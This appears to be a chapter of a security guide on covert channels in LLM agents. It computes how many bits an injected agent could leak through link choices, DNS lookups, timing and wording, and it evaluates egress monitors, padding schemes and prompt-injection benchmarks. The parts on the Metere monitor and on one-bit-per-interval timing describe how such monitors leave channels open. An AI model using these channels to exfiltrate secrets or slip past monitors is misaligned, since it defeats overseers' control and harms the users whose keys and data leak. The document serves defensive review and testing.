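Suppose an injected agent may open any of 1,024 approved links, and the attacker can see which ones it opens. If the agent and the attacker number the links the same way, each fetch carries 10 bits. A 128-bit key then takes 13 fetches, assuming every request arrives and in the right order. A proxy that shuffles the requests helps little, because 19 fetches are still enough if the agent opens each link at most once.

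A DNS lookup carries far more because the component can write most of the name. A name can have up to 253 characters. If the attacker's domain takes 11 of them and the dots take four, 238 remain. With an alphabet of 32 letters and digits, each character carries 5 bits and each name carries 1,190. A file of 4,096 bytes has 32,768 bits, so it needs 28 queries. The total is the same if one character in each name serves as a sequence number. The calculation assumes that the resolver forwards every name and that no query gets lost. If the component were limited to one query a minute, the leak would still take only about half an hour.

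The formula for noisy channels suits SNOOP, which infers a user's question from the agent's behaviour on the attacker's site. If no signal arrives, the attacker knows that she has learned nothing. A missed trigger therefore counts as an erasure, and the capacity shrinks in proportion to the share of trials that give a signal. For the choice among four links, Liang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.8% and a signal in 98.7% of trials:

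0.987 × (2 − 0.335 − 0.098) ≈ 1.55 bits per probe

At 6.4 seconds per probe, that is 0.24 bits per second. The same calculation for all six signals gives:

| Signal | Bits per probe | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Binary | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Count | 0.67 | 0.043 |
| Sequence | 0.55 | 0.039 |
| Timing | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Size | 0.19 | 0.020 |

A timing probe gives the attacker more information than a size probe but takes longer, so timing leaks less information per second. The figures assume that the four topics are equally likely, errors are evenly spread and probes are independent.

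SNOOP reveals only what the agent's choices depend on, so these figures do not mean that it could read a 128-bit key in 83 probes. The agent opens the reference that fits its task, and the key has no influence on that choice. An agent that obeys the attacker, however, can encode any secret it holds in its choice of links or DNS names. Offering more links does not help the attacker. With 16 topics, accuracy fell to 50%, and the formula gives about 1.05 bits per signal, compared with 1.57 for four topics.

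### Why a slow channel can still leak a key

Limiting a channel's speed protects a large database much better than it protects a short key, and it barely protects a yes-or-no fact. At one bit per minute, an attacker would learn in a minute whether a patient has a certain diagnosis.

The reviewer should compare how much data the channel can leak with the smallest amount an attacker could use, which may be less than a whole key or database. If 100 bits of a 128-bit key leak, about 270 million possibilities remain, and a computer can search them quickly if the attacker has a way to test each guess. A single card number from a database may also be worth stealing, and a 16-digit number holds at most about 50 bits because its last digit is calculated from the others.

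Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge how vulnerable a system is, and they also propose a "small message criterion". One reason is that capacity is a long-run average. A channel that carries ten bits and then closes for good has a long-run rate of zero, even though it has leaked ten bits.

The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes fixed-source systems, whose security fails once a small, fixed amount of information leaks, from continuous-source systems, whose security fails only if information leaks fast enough. A service that holds a signing key is a fixed-source system, so limiting the rate only delays the loss. The reviewer has to limit the total leaked over the key's lifetime, and the team has to replace the key before the leak could reach that total. A single bit is enough to reveal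 a yes-or-no fact, so the team must either remove the channel or accept that the fact may become known.

### A bit budget for outgoing messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes an egress monitor, a program that checks everything an agent sends. It addresses messages that carry hidden data even though they go to a permitted destination and contain no recognisable secret. An agent could hide bits in invisible characters, extra spaces, the order of fields, the choice between synonyms, or the lowest bits of an image's pixels.

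Each message goes through a series of stages that can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel it. The first stage removes invisible characters and puts fields into a standard order. Later stages standardise spacing and wording, and the last controls when messages go out. If a stage that is enforcing its rules crashes, the program cancels the message.

The program also gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a set rate. By design, it overestimates how many hidden bits a message could carry. For base64, a common way to write binary data as text, it counts 6 bits per character. Once the budget is used up, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

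If the budget starts at B bits and refills at r bits per hour, at most B + rT bits can leave in T hours. A budget of 20 bits that refills at one bit per hour would allow 44 bits out in the first day and a 128-bit key in four and a half days. A budget that protects a key should therefore not refill until someone has replaced the key. The program should also limit the total across all destinations, because otherwise an attacker who controls ten of them gets ten budgets. Both limits cover only the bits that the program counts, and an unfamiliar encoding that looks like ordinary prose might use up little or none of the budget.

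#### How Metere measured what remained

Metere tested the program with 15 encoders, each with a matching decoder. An encoder hides random bits in a message, the message goes through the program, and the decoder tries to recover the bits. The residual capacity is the mutual information between a hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log<sub>2</sub> [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between the hidden bit and the recovered bit is zero if the recovered bit doesn't depend on the hidden one. A common shortcut is to calculate it as 1 − H(a), where a is the decoder's accuracy. In a finite test, however, guessing is rarely right exactly 50% of the time, so the formula gives a small leak even when the channel is closed.

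Estimates of mutual information from a finite sample also tend to be too high. Metere corrects for this by subtracting (u − 1)(v − 1) / (2n ln 2) and counting any negative result as zero. Here u and v are the numbers of different hidden and recovered values, and n is the number of bits tested. For 1,000 bits and u = v = 2, the correction is about 0.0007 bits.

When every stage enforced its rules, 14 of the 15 channels fell to zero. The remaining channel was the average brightness of an image. The program can't make brightness uniform without ruining the picture, so it rounds it to one of eight levels, which leaves 3 bits per image.

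By default, several stages only record what they find, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. With these defaults, the average reduction for text is 60.2%. Spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 still carry all their hidden data, even though the program flagged them in every trial. A team that keeps the defaults gets much less protection than the main result suggests.

Metere tested his own system, Enclawed, against encoders and decoders he chose himself. A result of zero means only that the decoder tested recovered nothing, and a better one might succeed. The measurements leave out an optional stage in which a language model rephrases the message. The method is more useful to a reviewer than the scores, because anyone can add an encoder and repeat the test.

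#### One bit per opportunity

Timing was the hardest channel to close. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of its capacity, and random delays only weaken the channel. Releasing messages at fixed intervals reduced the measured capacity to zero.

That works against an agent that always has another message waiting, but an agent that sometimes stays silent can still signal one bit per interval by sending or not sending. Metere concedes that this choice always leaks one bit, but the agent can repeat it every interval. With one-minute intervals, it could leak a 128-bit key in just over two hours. Dummy messages in the empty intervals would hide the silences, but they are off by default.

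### Padding and batching

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system that gives an agent no direct access to files or network connections. The agent declares its task in advance, and a gateway carries out only the operations the task needs, such as sending a message. They expect that an agent could still signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its output, whether it makes a request at all, and its choice among acceptable wordings.

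| Channel | Metere | Zhao and colleagues | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of sending | Fixed intervals between messages | Requests go out in batches at fixed times | Which interval or batch the agent uses |
| Size | Limits on volume | Padding to blocks of a fixed size | 3 bits if a message can have one to eight blocks |
| Sending or not | Dummy messages, off by default | Limits on the number of requests | One bit per opportunity without dummy messages |
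| Wording | Standard spacing and synonyms | Templates with fixed options | 6 bits for three fields with four options each |

Zhao and colleagues describe a concept and report no measurements, but the formula log<sub>2</sub> N can be used to calculate how much information could still leak under their measures. If a batch can contain up to seven requests, an observer can distinguish eight counts, including zero, and learn 3 bits per batch. To hide the time, size and number of requests all at once, the gateway would have to send one block of the same size for every batch, using a dummy when the agent has nothing to send.

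This causes long delays for an agent that needs each answer before it can make its next request. If the gateway sends once a minute, ten such requests take about ten minutes. That may be acceptable for a nightly report but not for browsing the web. A template limits the number of options the agent can select from, but doesn't hide which ones it selects.

### Removing a channel or relying on refusal

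An attack on an agent may fail because a defence removed the hostile text, or because the model read the text and did not act on it. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures the two separately. Its tests use a document containing an instruction to print a marker, retrieved records containing another customer's secret, or a tool result containing a request for a forbidden action. Before the model runs, the test checks whether the marker, secret or forbidden action is still in the model's input.

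If it remains there in a share q of the attacks, the overall success rate is

R = q p<sub>open</sub> + (1 − q) p<sub>closed</sub>

Here p<sub>open</sub> is the attack's success rate when the model can see the target text, and it depends on how well the model resists the attack. p<sub>closed</sub> is the success rate when the text has been removed. It should be close to zero because the model would have to invent the text.

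Alpay and Alpay made 576 runs, half of them harmless controls, with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. A combination of filters and access rules removed the target text every time, and no attack succeeded. Putting markers around untrusted text removed nothing, and attacks succeeded in 43.8% of runs, compared with 37.5% without any defence.

The document test shows how a success rate alone can mislead. With no defence, the models printed the marker in none of 16 runs, the same as with the combined defence. But the instruction was in the model's input every time, and when markers surrounded it, one attack succeeded. If the runs were independent, 16 runs without a successful attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below 17%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 such runs, and the team would have to repeat them for every new model.

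The test checks only for the exact text, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could remain in the input and still count as removed. The test also evaluates the action a model proposes, so a real system still needs a check that rejects forbidden calls before they run.

A reviewer should record for each attack whether the design removed the channel or the model refused to use it. If the model only refused, the channel is still open, and the reviewer should estimate its capacity as if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

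### Setting the budget and testing it

Suppose the mail assistant is allowed to request one fixed web page after it has processed some mail. A hostile email cannot change the address, but it may be able to make that processing fail or take longer. If the site's owner can distinguish eight delays, there are nine outcomes, including no request, and each task can leak 3.2 bits. At 20 tasks a day, a 128-bit key in the mailbox could leak in just over two days. Sending the request at a fixed time leaves only two outcomes, so leaking the key would take more than six days. If the assistant makes all its web requests before it opens any mail, the mail cannot affect them.

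It makes sense to choose the last option, even though the assistant will no longer be able to take a tracking number from an email and look up the parcel. The user will have to copy the number into a new request.

For each channel that stays open, the record should include the secret, the smallest part worth stealing, and who can observe the signal. It should also include the bits per use, the maximum number of uses during the secret's lifetime, and the mechanism outside the component that enforces that limit.

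The team should test each boundary by running a harmless program inside it, with the component's real account and settings, and checking whether the program's effect appears on the other side. An agent has several boundaries to test: the sandbox, each tool that runs outside it, the quarantined model, and the start of the next session. Every test also needs a control, in which the tester deliberately opens the channel on a copy of the system and confirms that the test detects it. Without this control, the tester can't distinguish a closed channel from a broken test. The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes a model, a tool, the host or the settings.

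### The two examples after repair

In the server example, a card number is so short that even a slow side channel could reveal it. The billing service therefore moves to its own machine. The table includes the list of blocked addresses, which the original lacked.

| Attribute | Repair | What remains | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's network address | The database no longer accepts it as proof of identity, and the worker may not open connections | No known access | From the worker, try the database, local services and an outside host |
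| Database records | Billing logs in with a key and may use only a few operations | A captured billing service can misuse those operations | From billing, request a customer who is not due for an invoice |
| Card details | Billing runs on another machine | Nothing on this host | Process a test card, then search everything the worker can read |
| Process list | The worker has its own process-identifier namespace | Totals for the whole machine | List processes and compare system files with the host's |
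| Processor response time | Current updates, buffer clearing and predictor flushing | Signs of activity in the monitor and the log tool | Run the log tool at random times and try to predict them from the worker |
| Server's log | The monitor limits the worker's lines, and the log tool counts only failures the monitor saw itself | False statements in lines marked as the worker's | Report an invented failed login |
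| Blocked addresses | The monitor supplies the client's address | An attacker can get her own address blocked, along with anyone who shares it | Check that the invented login blocked nobody |
| Reply to the client | The worker holds only that client's data | Anything the worker holds | Put a marker in another customer's file and try to obtain it |

The assistant's table adds tool descriptions, which were also missing.

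| Attribute | Repair | What remains | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The mail tool keeps the login and can only read; the planner sees variable names | False summaries | Ask the tool to send and delete mail, and search the sandbox for the login |
| Fetched web pages | The planner sees variable names here too | False facts | Put a marker in a page and look for it in the planner's input |
| Requested web addresses | All web requests come before any mail | The choice of links can reveal the user's question | Send an email that asks for a web request and check the site's log |
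| Package requests | A company-run copy of the repository, with no DNS or other connection | Requests visible to anyone who can read the repository's log | Look up a new name and request an outside package |
| Saved notes | Notes keep their labels, and later planners see only a description | False facts in the notes | Save a marker and look for it in the next session's planner input |
| Working folder | Only file formats that cannot run code | Misleading contents | Try to save a script and a settings file |
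| Tool descriptions | The team approves each version | Mistakes in the review | Change a description and confirm that the agent will not load it |
| Answer to the user | The display loads no outside images and shows no links written by the model | Misleading advice, and a length that the network can see | Put an image address in an answer and check the server's log |

A bit budget does not cover false summaries and misleading advice, because the harm comes from what the user believes and does. For these entries, the reviewer should state which decisions the user may base on the assistant's answer alone and which require reading the original email.
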